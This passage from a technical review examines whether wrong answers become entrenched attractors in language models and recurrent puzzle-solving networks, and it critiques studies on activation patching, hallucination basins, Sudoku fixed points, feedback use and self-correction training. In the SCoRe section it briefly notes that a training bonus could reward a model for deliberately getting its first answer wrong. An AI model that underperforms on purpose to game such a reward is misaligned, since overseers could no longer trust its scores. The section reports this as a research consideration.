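A useless patch would produce an asymmetry larger than the average in the experiment. The asymmetry may therefore exist only because the model usually gets these prompts wrong.

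The false states may still have had an effect, because restarting is an imperfect baseline. A run that has already begun truthfully should end false less often than a new one. A better control would copy in a state from another true run of the same prompt and count how many runs ended false. Akarlar ran the equivalent control only for correction, by copying states between false runs. Three of 24 runs ended true, compared with eight of 24 when the copied states came from true runs, at the best layer. A difference that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

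The best-layer figures also exaggerate the effects, because they are the highest of 28 noisy results. If every layer had exactly the average rate, the best of them would still reach 87.5% corruption more than half the time, and the same is true of 33.3% correction. Results also varied when the same patch was repeated. At layer 20, corruption was 87.5% in one sweep and 58.3% in another. Correction with a single patched step was 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% in three sweeps, so the rise to 33.3% with four patched steps is anywhere from about 4 to 21 percentage points, depending on which sweep is used for comparison.

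### Other reasons why breaking is easier than repairing

Even a real asymmetry between breaking and repairing answers could come from how a network's components combine, without any attractor. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which a component C gives the right output only if both A and B do. Corrupting either A or B breaks the answer, but restoring one of them doesn't repair it if the other is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two, repairing is easier than breaking.

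Patching hidden activations can also damage a model's performance. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) took problems that a model solved only sometimes and tried to repair its wrong reasoning traces with hidden states from correct ones. Blending the two states equally cut a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to zero, apparently because the new state didn't fit the surrounding computation. A failed repair is therefore poor evidence that the wrong answer was hard to leave.

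The same paper also tested revision. When a probe flagged a likely error and the model tried again, accuracy fell by 3%. When the researchers used the correct answers to choose which traces to revise, accuracy rose by only 1%. Whatever the reason the patches failed, ordinary revision mostly left these errors in place or replaced them with other errors.

When a model gives a wrong answer, it sometimes also assigns considerable probability to the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examines the first token of short answers from nine instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests). In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model had given at least 20% probability to tokens that could begin the right answer. But most of these wrong answers began with such a token themselves, as when "Adam" led to Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith, so the probability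 may have been for the wrong answer all along. Without those cases, the share is 3% to 10%.

In those remaining cases, larger instruction-tuned models gave the wrong token a higher probability. The average rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in versions without instruction tuning. Akarlar's results for a small model may therefore not carry over to the models people use. But Yeom and colleagues measured the probability of a model's first choice, and a high-probability choice could still be easy to revise.

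### A theory of basins across layers

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, propose a mathematical account of hallucinations, which are fluent but false outputs. They find the model's default state at each layer by averaging its hidden states over 1,000 uninformative inputs, such as "The" and "Hello". They call a ball of radius r around the default state a hallucination basin if any state that enters it stays there through the later layers and every state inside it produces the same output whatever the input was.

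Their trapping theorem assumes that each layer in some block multiplies a state's distance from the default by at most α, where α is below 1. A state that starts in a ball of radius r around the default is then at most αᵏr from it after k layers. If α is 0.8, ten layers bring a state from the edge of the ball to within 0.11r of the default. The result is correct, but assuming that each layer shrinks the distance is already assuming that states get trapped.

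A second theorem is meant to show that trapped states ignore context. Cherukuri and Varshney assume that the output changes by at most κ per unit of change in the hidden state, and conclude that a change of size ε alters the output by at most κε. This restates the assumption, and it would hold equally well around a state that gives the right answer. Two different contexts can produce states up to 2r apart inside the ball, so their outputs can differ by up to 2κr. The theorem guarantees similar outputs only if κr is small, which they don't establish.

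A third theorem tries to derive the shrinking from the structure of a transformer when attention is spread almost evenly over the input. The proof finds that a layer multiplies distances by up to

α = N(1 + A + F),

where N, A and F limit how strongly normalization, attention and the feed-forward part of the layer respond to a change. It assumes that N is below 1 and then takes α to be below 1 as well, which doesn't follow. If N is 0.9 and A and F are both 0.3, α is 1.44, so the bound allows the distance to grow.

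The experiments measure how well a state's position relative to the average true state and the average false state predicts whether it is true or false, which is different from what the definition describes. The table gives the chance of ranking a random false example as more likely to be false than a random true one. Guessing would give 50%. The smaller models have 1 to 3 billion parameters.

| Task | Four smaller models | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
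|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions needing several facts) | 91–100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| HaluEval (factual questions) | 73–99% | 57% | 70% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 61–77% | 94% | 94% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 52–73% | Not tested | Not tested |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 51–68% | Not tested | Not tested |

Cherukuri and Varshney say that clear basins form on factual questions, which have one right answer, but not on misconceptions, where a model confidently recalls something false. The smaller models broadly fit this pattern, but the two larger ones reverse it. Three of the smaller models also separated true from false perfectly on MuSiQue in one of their first three layers. The prompts include an answer along with the question, so this early separation may come from superficial differences between the answers in the dataset. Two groups of states can also be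 easy to tell apart without either being an attractor.

Pushing true hidden states towards the average false state raised the estimated probability of hallucination more than pushing them in a random direction. But the test used five prompts, and the estimate came from a classifier trained on hidden states. A classifier that has learned where false states lie will label a state moved there as false. Scoring the text the model then wrote would be much more convincing.

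Convergence across layers can also be unrelated to error. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, found that activations for questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom, which share almost no words, reach nearly the same region at layer 24 of Llama 3.1. Activations for questions about Python converge at layer 19. The activations are converging by subject, and the model can presumably say both true and false things about Gandalf from the same region.

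### Layers, tokens and revisions

Three different processes are easy to confuse here, and only the last is reflection:

| What changes | One step | What would keep a wrong answer in place |
|---|---|---|
| One token's state inside the network | One layer | Later layers undo a push towards another answer |
| The text as the model writes it | One token | The words so far make the same answer more likely |
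| The answer under repeated review | One complete review | Each review ends with the same answer |

Computation through a model's layers stops after a fixed number of steps, and each layer has its own weights, so no single rule repeats. Terms such as "fixed point" therefore apply only loosely, except in recurrent models that reuse the same layers. When a model writes, however, the same rule produces every token. A review treated as one step contains hundreds or thousands of these tokens, and the model may reject its answer at any point during the review.

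Stability in one process is weak evidence of stability in the others. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) tested whether the residual stream returned to its usual path after being moved to new positions at different depths. It recovered fairly well when moved in the middle layers, but often ended up far from that path when moved at the start or near the end. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions in which small changes to the state after the first layer hardly affect the output. The boundaries of these regions sharpen during training. Both papers describe how the network responds to a disturbance while computing one prediction, before it has written an answer to review.

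In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) compared how small disturbances develop across layers and across tokens in a small reasoning model with greedy decoding. Within a single forward pass, a disturbance grew in the early layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last few. They also generated text from pairs of nearly identical inputs. In about 90% of pairs, the two outputs began with the same tokens, then differed at one token and quickly diverged. A disturbance can therefore shrink in the last layers and still change the text that follows.

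In Akarlar's experiments, true and false runs usually began to differ right after the first generated token, which the paper calls "early commitment". They could not have differed sooner, because identical prompts give identical predictions until a sampled token differs. Once one run has produced "Naypyidaw" and another "Yangon", the model is continuing different texts. This early split doesn't show whether a later review would change "Yangon".

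### An experiment that would include reflection

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing recovery through reflection. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic. The model sometimes stopped mid-answer, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. Activations associated with self-correction were elevated during the off-topic text, before the model wrote any correction. The analysis covers only successful recoveries, 146 of them, so it can't give the probability of recovery. It also doesn't show whether a model would return to a particular wrong answer, because the recoveries are returns to the task.

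A better test of entrenchment would use questions that a model answers correctly about half the time, which removes the base-rate problem. The model would review each first answer for one, three or ten rounds. The experimenter would then patch in a state from a review that reached a different answer, stop patching, and let the reviews continue to see whether the model returns to its earlier answer. Controls would use no patch, or a state from another review that reached the same answer. Reliably distinguishing a 50% return rate from a 60% one would take about 400 trials per condition, compared with Akarlar's 24.

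The experimenter should also vary the amount of reflection, to check whether the answer settles because of reflection or simply because the text gets longer. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) describes a steering method that can push a model towards either longer or quicker thinking. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering suppresses reflection more easily than it induces it, and that plain instructions to reflect work better than steering. The experimenter could therefore ask for reflection in every run and use steering to suppress it in half of them, while keeping the text about the same length.

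If reflection deepens the basin around a wrong answer, a model whose hidden activations are pushed away from that answer should return to it more often after ten rounds of review than after one, given equally strong pushes. The increase should be smaller when steering suppresses reflection. If right answers show the same increase, reflection is stabilising whatever answer the model already has. If only right answers show it, reflection is helping the model distinguish them from wrong ones.

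## Recurrent reasoning models: where attractors can be computed

A recurrent reasoning model applies the same network to its internal state many times before it answers, so terms such as "fixed point" and "basin" apply to it literally. Researchers can start the model from any state, run it, and see where it ends up.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 2025 network with 27 million parameters, solves puzzles such as Sudoku in this way. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, write its rule as

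zᵢ₊₁ = F(zᵢ, x),

where x is the puzzle, z is the long list of numbers that makes up the model's state, and F is the trained network. The puzzle goes back in at every step. A decoder can turn any z into a filled grid, so researchers can read off an answer after each step. The model always starts from the same z and uses no random numbers, so repeated runs on one puzzle are identical. It takes up to 16 steps by default.

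During training, the model produces a grid after every step, and the training program compares that grid with the solution. To save memory, the program adjusts each step without tracing the effects of earlier ones. HRM's designers justified this shortcut by assuming that right answers are fixed points, meaning that the model stops updating its state once it has the right answer.

### A long plateau, then the solution

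HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus with one solution each. Ren and Liu found that its error on an individual puzzle drops quickly at first, stays level for many steps, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. The model appears to improve its answers gradually when the error is averaged over all puzzles, but the average falls smoothly only because the sudden drops come at different steps on different puzzles.

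They sorted the runs into four kinds:

| Kind of run | What the state does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few steps | Right |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point, then jumps to the solution | Right |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates without settling | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a spurious fixed point, which decodes to a wrong grid | Wrong |

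For one puzzle of the second kind, Ren and Liu started the model from many states on a flat slice of the state space. From states closer to the correct fixed point, the model solved the puzzle in one or two steps. From states closer to the spurious one, it stayed there for many steps, and sometimes permanently. A clear boundary separated the two regions. This is the persistence test described earlier, with one question and many starting points, and here the outcome does depend on the start.

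HRM has no randomness, so a state inside an attractor's basin can never leave it. A run that lingers near a wrong answer and then solves the puzzle was therefore never trapped in the strict sense. The earlier example map shows how this can happen if we add an input, h:

x → x + 0.5(x − x³ − h).

When h is 0, the attractors are at −1 and 1, with an unstable fixed point at 0. As h rises, the upper attractor and the unstable point move towards each other. They are at 0.79 and 0.34 when h is 0.3, and they meet and vanish when h is about 0.385. When h is 0.4, only the lower attractor is left. A run that starts at 1 still spends about 20 steps between 0.7 and 0.5, where the updates are so small that anyone who stopped watching after 20 steps would probably think it was stuck. It crosses zero at step 35 and reaches −1.16 three steps later.

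Ren and Liu also suggest why the model's state stays at some wrong grids. They count rule violations: a digit that appears three times in one row, column or box adds two to the count, and a correct grid scores zero. Along the line from the spurious fixed point to the correct one, the count rose slightly before falling to zero. A process that accepted only changes reducing the count would therefore get stuck at the wrong grid. Ren and Liu caution that it is too early to say HRM works this way.

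### Right answers that the model abandons

On the hard test puzzles, HRM always kept the right answer once it found it. Ren and Liu then gave it grids missing only one row or one cell. On these it stayed at the right answer only about 75% of the time. In some runs it completed the grid within two steps and then changed it to an incorrect one. In others it never produced a correct grid, even with a single cell to fill, because nothing in its design stops it from overwriting the digits it was given.

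So the designers' assumption was false for easy puzzles. Ren and Liu attribute this to the training set, which contained only very hard puzzles, so the model had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. The same model therefore gets stuck on some wrong answers and moves away from some right ones.

### Three remedies

As a first remedy, Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles.

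The other two remedies give the model more chances to land in the right basin. One has the model solve nine versions of the puzzle with the digits relabelled, so that every 3 might become a 7, and then translates the answers back. HRM treats the digits as unrelated symbols, so each version sends the state along a different path. The other runs ten copies of the model saved at different points in training. Both remedies choose the most common answer, ignoring runs that never signal that they have finished.

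| Version of HRM | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% |
| Easier training puzzles | 59.9% |
| Ten saved copies | 64.2% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% |
| Saved copies and relabelled digits | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing rather than reasoning, because extra attempts help it so much. The relabelling result uses the original weights, so it is fairly strong evidence for a narrower claim, that the network could already solve many of the puzzles it had failed and went wrong because of the path it happened to take. The easier training puzzles add only 4.9 points alone but 11.5 on top of the other two remedies, perhaps because a run's vote counts only if the run keeps the right answer until it finishes.

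On a set of hard mazes, the same remedies without the easier training puzzles raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%. Spurious fixed points were rarer on the mazes, and the model failed mostly because it could not hold a correct answer.

### More steps or more starting points

Extra computation can go into running the same state for longer or into starting again from other states. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang and colleagues predict which will help from the attractors that a puzzle has:

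| Attractors for the puzzle | More steps | More starting points |
|---|---|---|
| None that decodes to the right answer | No help | No help |
| Right and wrong ones | Help only inside the right basin | Help most |
| A right one with a small or weak basin | Help the state settle once inside | Help, up to a point |
| A right one with a broad, stable basin | Help reliably | Add little |

Their own model starts from random states, so it can attempt the same puzzle many times. On Sudoku-Extreme, increasing the steps from 16 to 64 raised accuracy from 86.4% to 93.0%, and running 64 steps from each of 128 starting points raised it to 99.8%. On mazes with only one shortest path, accuracy in the same three settings was 82.2%, 88.9% and 93.0%. Extra starting points helped only if each run had at least about four steps, presumably because shorter runs didn't get near any attractor.

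These figures don't show that restarts are the better use of computation, since 128 runs use 128 times as much of it as one. The fairest comparison is on a smaller set of Sudokus, where a single run of 1,024 steps reached 96.1% and 128 runs of 64 steps reached 97.9% with eight times the computation.

Whether more steps help also depends on the puzzle. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller relative of HRM. With many more steps, the model produced a correct answer at some point on 98.2% of Sudokus, up from 86.0%. On hard mazes the share stayed at 91.6%. When the model had to choose among its successive answers without a checker, the extra steps lowered its maze accuracy to 85.1%.

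### Wrong answers that survive noise

Shi and colleagues then examined 4,320 Sudokus that one trained copy of the model could not solve even with extra steps. The state had come to rest, or very nearly, in only 239 of them. In 4,073 it kept moving irregularly without reaching the solution. Spurious fixed points account for about 6% of these failures, far less than one might expect from Ren and Liu's examples, although the two models differ.

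Shi and colleagues in effect tested basin stability for the 239 that came to rest. They added random noise to each state 16 times at each of seven strengths, the largest about as big as the state itself, and let the model run for another 64 steps. None of the 26,768 trials ended with a different answer or reached a correct one along the way.

The states were much less stable than the answers. After the weakest noise, 75% returned to their old neighbourhood within the 64 steps, but only 6.8% did after the strongest. The rest had reached other states that decode to the same wrong grid, or were still on their way back. Anyone tracking only the states would have concluded that strong noise usually worked.

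The moving failures were nearly as persistent. At every noise strength, at least 99.8% returned to the region where they had been wandering, and even the strongest noise led to a right answer only 0.13% of the time. This fits an attractor that is a set of states instead of a single point. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers judged a return by the size of the region, and a large region is easy to return to.

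Shi and colleagues found that noise worked far better when they added it to the starting state. Its success rate dropped sharply after only two steps, so the model seems to enter the wrong basin very early. Direction also mattered, since pushes calculated from the known solution freed some states that random pushes did not.

### Changing the puzzle

The puzzle x is part of the update rule, so changing it changes the map. Shi and colleagues filled in one blank cell with a guess and ran the model again, either from the failed state or from the usual starting state. The model could change the guess, and they checked the result against the original puzzle.

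| Earlier failure | Digit filled in | Solved from the failed state | Solved from a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Right | 0% | 74% |
| At rest | Wrong | 0% | 10% |
| Still moving | Right | 50% | 61% |
| Still moving | Wrong | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The first row shows the clearest case of entrenchment in these models. Given a correct hint, the model often solved the puzzle from a fresh start, but the hint never helped when the model continued from its old state.

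Right answers were just as hard to dislodge. Shi and colleagues took 431 solved puzzles and filled in wrong digits, 16 per puzzle. When the model continued from the solved state, it ended with the right answer in all 6,896 trials. When it started fresh with the same wrong digits, it found the right answer only 15% of the time. Iteration in this model preserves the answer it has already reached, right or wrong.

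Changing the input can also remove a wrong attractor, as raising h does in the example map. Shi and colleagues proved this for small models trained on 4×4 Sudoku. They gradually changed the input from the original puzzle to the same puzzle with one extra digit, and looked for a point where a stable wrong fixed point meets an unstable one and both vanish. They confirmed each case with a computer calculation that strictly bounds rounding errors. The proof is complete for 51 of the 376 combinations of failed puzzle and extra digit.

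When a wrong attractor disappears, the model doesn't always reach the right answer. The extra digit was correct in 42 of the 51 cases. In 31 of those 42, the model went from its old state to the solution just past the point where the wrong fixed point vanished. In ten it went to a different wrong answer, and in one it returned to the same wrong answer. The certificates cover only the neighbourhood of the meeting point, and the inputs along the way are blends that don't correspond to real puzzles.

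In the full-size Sudoku model, this mechanism seems to explain little of the benefit. When Shi and colleagues filled in a digit and continued from the 239 resting states, 98.3% of the runs ended at rest with the same wrong answer, so a wrong fixed point usually remained. The start of the run seems to matter more. When they rearranged the rows and columns of the 239 puzzles in ways that keep the rules intact and restarted the model, it solved the puzzle in 35.4% of attempts. It still succeeded in 34.6% when they used the rearranged puzzle for only the first step and then switched back to the original, so changing that one step was enough to send many runs into another basin.

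Their full method searches over filled-in digits and rearranged puzzles, restarting each time. It reached 99.7% on Sudoku-Extreme without access to a checker.

The experiments agree fairly well that more iterations help a run that is already heading for the right answer, even if it has a long plateau to cross. If the run is in a wrong basin, more iterations preserve the error unless noise can move the state out. Random noise did this mainly near the start of a run.

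### Training decides which answers are stable

*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training shapes the basins. Its network receives the puzzle, a noisy grid and its own previous answer, and returns a new answer as a probability for every digit in every cell. The network is closer than HRM to a language model revising its text because it feeds back a complete, readable answer.

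Feeding back the previous answer raised the share of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved from 13.1% to 32.6%, but further rounds did not help. Successive answers became more alike while the model assigned less and less probability to the correct digits, so it was growing more confident in wrong grids. This resembles a deepening attractor basin, although growing confidence is not the same as a falling escape rate.

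Helbling and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between training and use. In training, the "previous answer" came from a single pass over a noisy version of the true solution, but in use it came from many rounds of the model's own work and included kinds of errors the model had never learned to correct. They therefore trained the model further on answers from its own 16-round runs, with the true solution still as the target. It then solved 99.2% of the puzzles. Tsui similarly attributes the blind spot in language models to training data with too few examples of correction.

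The size of the change between rounds shows how far the model has settled. Before the new training, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, but afterwards it separated them almost perfectly.

Convergence alone can't show whether an answer is correct. Suppose that every update within some basin multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, where L is below 1. A state that moves by r in the next step is then within r/(1 − L) of the fixed point. If L is 0.8 and r is 0.01, the distance is at most 0.05. This bound holds whether the fixed point decodes to a correct grid or an incorrect one. Huang and colleagues found that, in a model with ordinary training, choosing the run that had settled most could do worse than a majority vote. After they trained the model from random starting states and with noise at every step, choosing that run did as well as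 the vote or better. The same changes raised accuracy on their mazes from 44.9% to 82.2% without extra steps at inference.

But making wrong answers less stable isn't enough to improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues retrained the Tiny Recursive Model on mazes with several equally short paths. The original training data gave one path per maze, chosen by a consistent procedure, and the model's outputs that differed from the expected path hardly ever changed with more steps. When Shi and colleagues replaced each path with a randomly chosen shortest path, 53% of such outputs kept changing, but overall accuracy fell from 91.6% to 53.1%.

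On 469 mazes that this less stable model had failed, continuing to 256 steps led to a valid path in 11% of cases. Using the same total number of steps for 15 noisy restarts produced at least one valid path in up to 31%. The scoring favored restarts because any one of the 15 could succeed, and a user would still need a way to identify the successful one.

### Fixed points in a language model

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) applied the idea to language with Attractor Models of 140 million to 770 million parameters. An ordinary transformer first produces an internal representation of the next token, and a second network then refines it repeatedly until it almost stops changing. The largest model had a perplexity of 12.1 on held-out text, compared with 13.1 for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

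Once the models were trained, though, refinement added almost nothing. Quality peaked after one step, and the largest model did about as well with none. Training had taught the first network to make proposals already close to the fixed point. More iterations didn't help because these proposals needed little further refinement, not because the model was stuck in an error.

These fixed points also arise in computing a single token, not in reviewing a finished answer. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad find the fixed point with a solver that combines several past states. Such a solver can reach fixed points that are not attractors, because simply repeating the update would move the state away from them. Good predictions from these models therefore don't show that their wrong predictions are attractors.

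### How far the comparison with revised text goes

The spurious fixed points in these studies all come from small networks, and HRM, with 27 million parameters, is near the top of the range. Nearly all the puzzles are grids with exact rules, and most of the detailed evidence comes from Sudoku. Each Sudoku has one solution, so every stable state is clearly right or wrong. An essay or a medical question may have several good answers, and a model that settled on one of them would not be making an error.

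The updates are also mostly deterministic, whereas sampling gives a language model some chance of abandoning its answer in every round. The noise results suggest that this chance may not be enough, but Shi and colleagues added random noise to a list of numbers. A sampled sentence such as "the second step assumes what it is trying to prove" is a much more specific push, perhaps closer to the pushes they calculated from the solution.

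The inputs also differ. HRM receives the same puzzle at every step, while a language model's input grows each round as reviews are added to the transcript. This could make an answer more or less stable.

Restarting probably carries over best to language models, because they can also discard an answer and begin again. Sampling can make each new attempt different, so they don't need a relabelled puzzle or a random internal state.

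## Comparisons of remedies: external feedback, training and fresh attempts

Restarting helped the small recurrent models far more than running them for longer. Researchers have tried several other changes to how language models revise, and each also tests entrenchment by showing what it takes to make a model abandon a wrong answer.

### What a test result adds

A model rereading its answer can draw only on the question, the answer and its own weights. Rereading can still help, since the model may work out something it missed, as when it checks a SAT solution clause by clause. But a model that has a fact wrong will probably use the same wrong fact in its check. A test result, by contrast, depends on what the program does when it runs, not on the model's assessment of it, and a formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

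When most answers are already right, even a fairly accurate review can spoil more right answers than it fixes wrong ones, as the one-round formula showed. A well-designed test can miss errors, but it fails only incorrect programs. Any new text can make a model rewrite more, as the outside check in *The Mirror Loop* did, but a failed test also shows which answers need rewriting.

### Models that hear they are wrong

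In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well models use good feedback. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model explains the mistake without revealing the correct answer. The second model has the correct answer and, for some question sets, a full worked solution. The solver then tries again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds. It retries only the questions it got wrong, so accuracy can't fall.

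The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Their accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target, which was the accuracy they would have reached by making full use of the feedback. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024 and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is roughly five to seven problems.

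To find out why errors remained, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify Claude's failed runs on four of the question sets. It attributed 63% to 100% of the failures, depending on the set, to Claude not using good feedback, and most of the rest to bad feedback. Human readers agreed with its labels 96% of the time. Some of these percentages probably describe very few questions. For example, the 85.7% to 14.3% split for Claude with extended thinking on GPQA would fit seven questions divided six to one.

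A model can fail to use feedback without repeating its earlier answer. In one task, models had to multiply five-digit numbers using the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20% right. A model could interpret the feedback on its mistake correctly and still make another.

Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence that errors persist. With four options, a solver that never repeated a rejected choice would be right by its fourth attempt. With only the simplest feedback, "The answer is wrong!", Llama-4-Maverick finished at about 86% on GPQA, so it must have repeated rejected choices on about one question in seven. Jiang and colleagues report that models often stuck to one or two options throughout. Detailed feedback raised Maverick's accuracy to 96.5%, correcting about three quarters of these errors.

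Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round helped very little. Sampling 25 answers and picking one at random from those the solver hadn't already tried worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target. On multiple-choice questions, this procedure eliminates options for the model, so the gain there doesn't show that the model used the feedback better.

Jiang and colleagues also tested four possible causes and found little support for any of them:

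- Confidence in the first answer did not predict whether the solver would eventually get a multiplication right. If confident answers sat in deeper basins, it should have. But they measured confidence as the average probability of every token in the response, most of which are routine wording.
- Familiarity with the subject, estimated from Wikipedia page views, showed no consistent pattern.
- The number of reasoning steps a problem needed had almost no correlation with resistance.
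- Different models got stuck on different questions, with little overlap.

The last result suggests that the errors are specific to particular models, like the trivia errors that Tran found even in fresh chats. If the stubborn questions were simply the hardest ones, most of the models should have gotten them wrong.

### Going back to the step that went wrong

A model can also restart partway through a solution. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests a method in which the model writes one step per paragraph. If the answer seems wrong, the model names the first faulty step. The software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. In an ordinary review, the faulty text would stay in the model's input.

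When an answer key decided which solutions to reopen, eight open models gained 15 to 31 percentage points. They gained less when they had to quote the faulty passage from an unstructured solution than when they could give the number of the faulty step in a structured one. Part of this difference arose because the software could not use 27% of the quotations, compared with under 1% of the step numbers. When both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters chose a location after the first error 25% of the time with structured solutions, compared with 30% with unstructured ones. Structure did not reduce this error in smaller models.

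New attempts were 2.7 times as likely to succeed when they started before the first error as when they started after it. This fits the idea that a mistake left in the text keeps the model on a wrong answer. But errors may also be harder to locate in harder problems, which would explain some of the difference.

Without an answer key, the models had to judge their own solutions. Across all rounds, they flagged 76% of wrong answers and accepted 75% of right ones. They ended up correcting 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and changing 3.9% of the initially right ones to wrong. By the one-round formula, those rates raise accuracy only for a model that starts below about 73%.

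The models also became much worse at recognising right answers in later rounds. This may be another effect of mixing unlike questions, rather than a sign that reflection worsens a model's judgement. A question leaves the loop when the model accepts an answer to it, so later rounds contain mostly questions on which the model tends to reject right answers. Suppose it accepts right answers 98% of the time on 90 questions and 10% of the time on ten others. It accepts 89% in the first round, which happens to match the real figure. If it replaces each rejected answer with another right one, it accepts only 25% in the second round, even though its acceptance rate on each question hasn't changed.

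### Training a model to revise

Before reasoning models became common, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced a training method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first showed how simpler methods fail. One such method trained a model on successful revisions by its earlier self. The model got better at fixing the errors in those revisions but worse at fixing the new errors it made after training.

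The other failure was collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it. One trained model scored 55.0% both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This is close to the identity map described at the start, where every answer is a fixed point. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second answer also led towards collapse, because a model can score just as well on the training problems by getting the first answer right and copying it.

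SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can therefore improve its score only by revising better. In the second stage, it earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus of

α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. If α is 2, the second answer earns 3 for fixing an error, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for spoiling a right answer.

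This bonus could in principle reward a model for getting its first answer wrong on purpose. Over both answers, a model that is wrong and then right earns 3, while one that is right twice earns 2. There is little sign that the model learned to do this, since its first-answer accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

Kumar and colleagues report fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all problems. Dividing the fixed share by the share of first answers that were wrong gives the correction rate, and dividing the spoiled share by the share that were right gives the corruption rate. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

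| | Accuracy, first to second answer | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6% to 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0% to 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| HumanEval, original Gemini 1.0 Pro | 53.7% to 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4% to 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

Revision lowered accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone, which the verify-first prompt later did for GPT-4o-mini without any training. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers, but the increase was only from 13 fixes to 25, out of 164 problems.

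### Training on single steps and past errors

A newer method, from *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), trains models on single steps of a solution. In the first stage, the model is given a correct beginning and learns to prefer a right next step over a wrong one. In the second, the beginning ends in a mistake, and the model learns to prefer a phrase such as "Wait" followed by a corrected step over continuing from the mistake.

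Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K across seven models, and slightly more when the training examples also explained each mistake. With the second stage alone, two versions of Qwen2-7B fell from 53.9% and 55.7% on MATH to 53.1%. Kang and colleagues similarly found that training on rechecks mostly improved first answers.

Catching more errors didn't make Llama-3.1-8B more accurate. Models trained with two older methods flagged 50% and 55% of wrong steps, compared with 33% and 36% for the two versions of the new method. Yet the older methods scored only 48.5% and 48.7% on MATH, below the original model's 50.4%, while the new versions scored 51.0% and 51.7%. The older methods may have spoiled more right steps, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened. Its "self-correction rate" doesn't measure this either, and the paper uses the term inconsistently,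 defining it as the accuracy of solutions that contain a self-correction but discussing it as the frequency of self-correction. Every example in the second training stage contains a mistake, so this stage doesn't teach the model to leave right steps alone.

In one of the paper's successful examples, the model reached the right answer without a valid argument. The problem asks for the largest possible value of a² + b² + c² + d² when the four numbers are non-negative and add up to 1. The model applied an inequality in the wrong direction and got 1/4, then declared the previous step incorrect and gave the correct answer, 1.

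Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ScRPO*, trained two small reasoning models on the models' own mistakes. They saved wrong solutions to problems that the model solved in about a third to two thirds of 12 attempts. Every five training steps, they showed the model some of these solutions, told it that each was wrong, and had it write an analysis and a new solution. If the new solution was right, the training reinforced the analysis but not the new solution.

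The share of new solutions that were right rose from 15.2% to a peak of 31.9% for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, and from 8.4% to 19.0% for the smaller one. These are correction rates for a model that has been told its answer is wrong. The pool contained no right answers, so we can't calculate a corruption rate from it.

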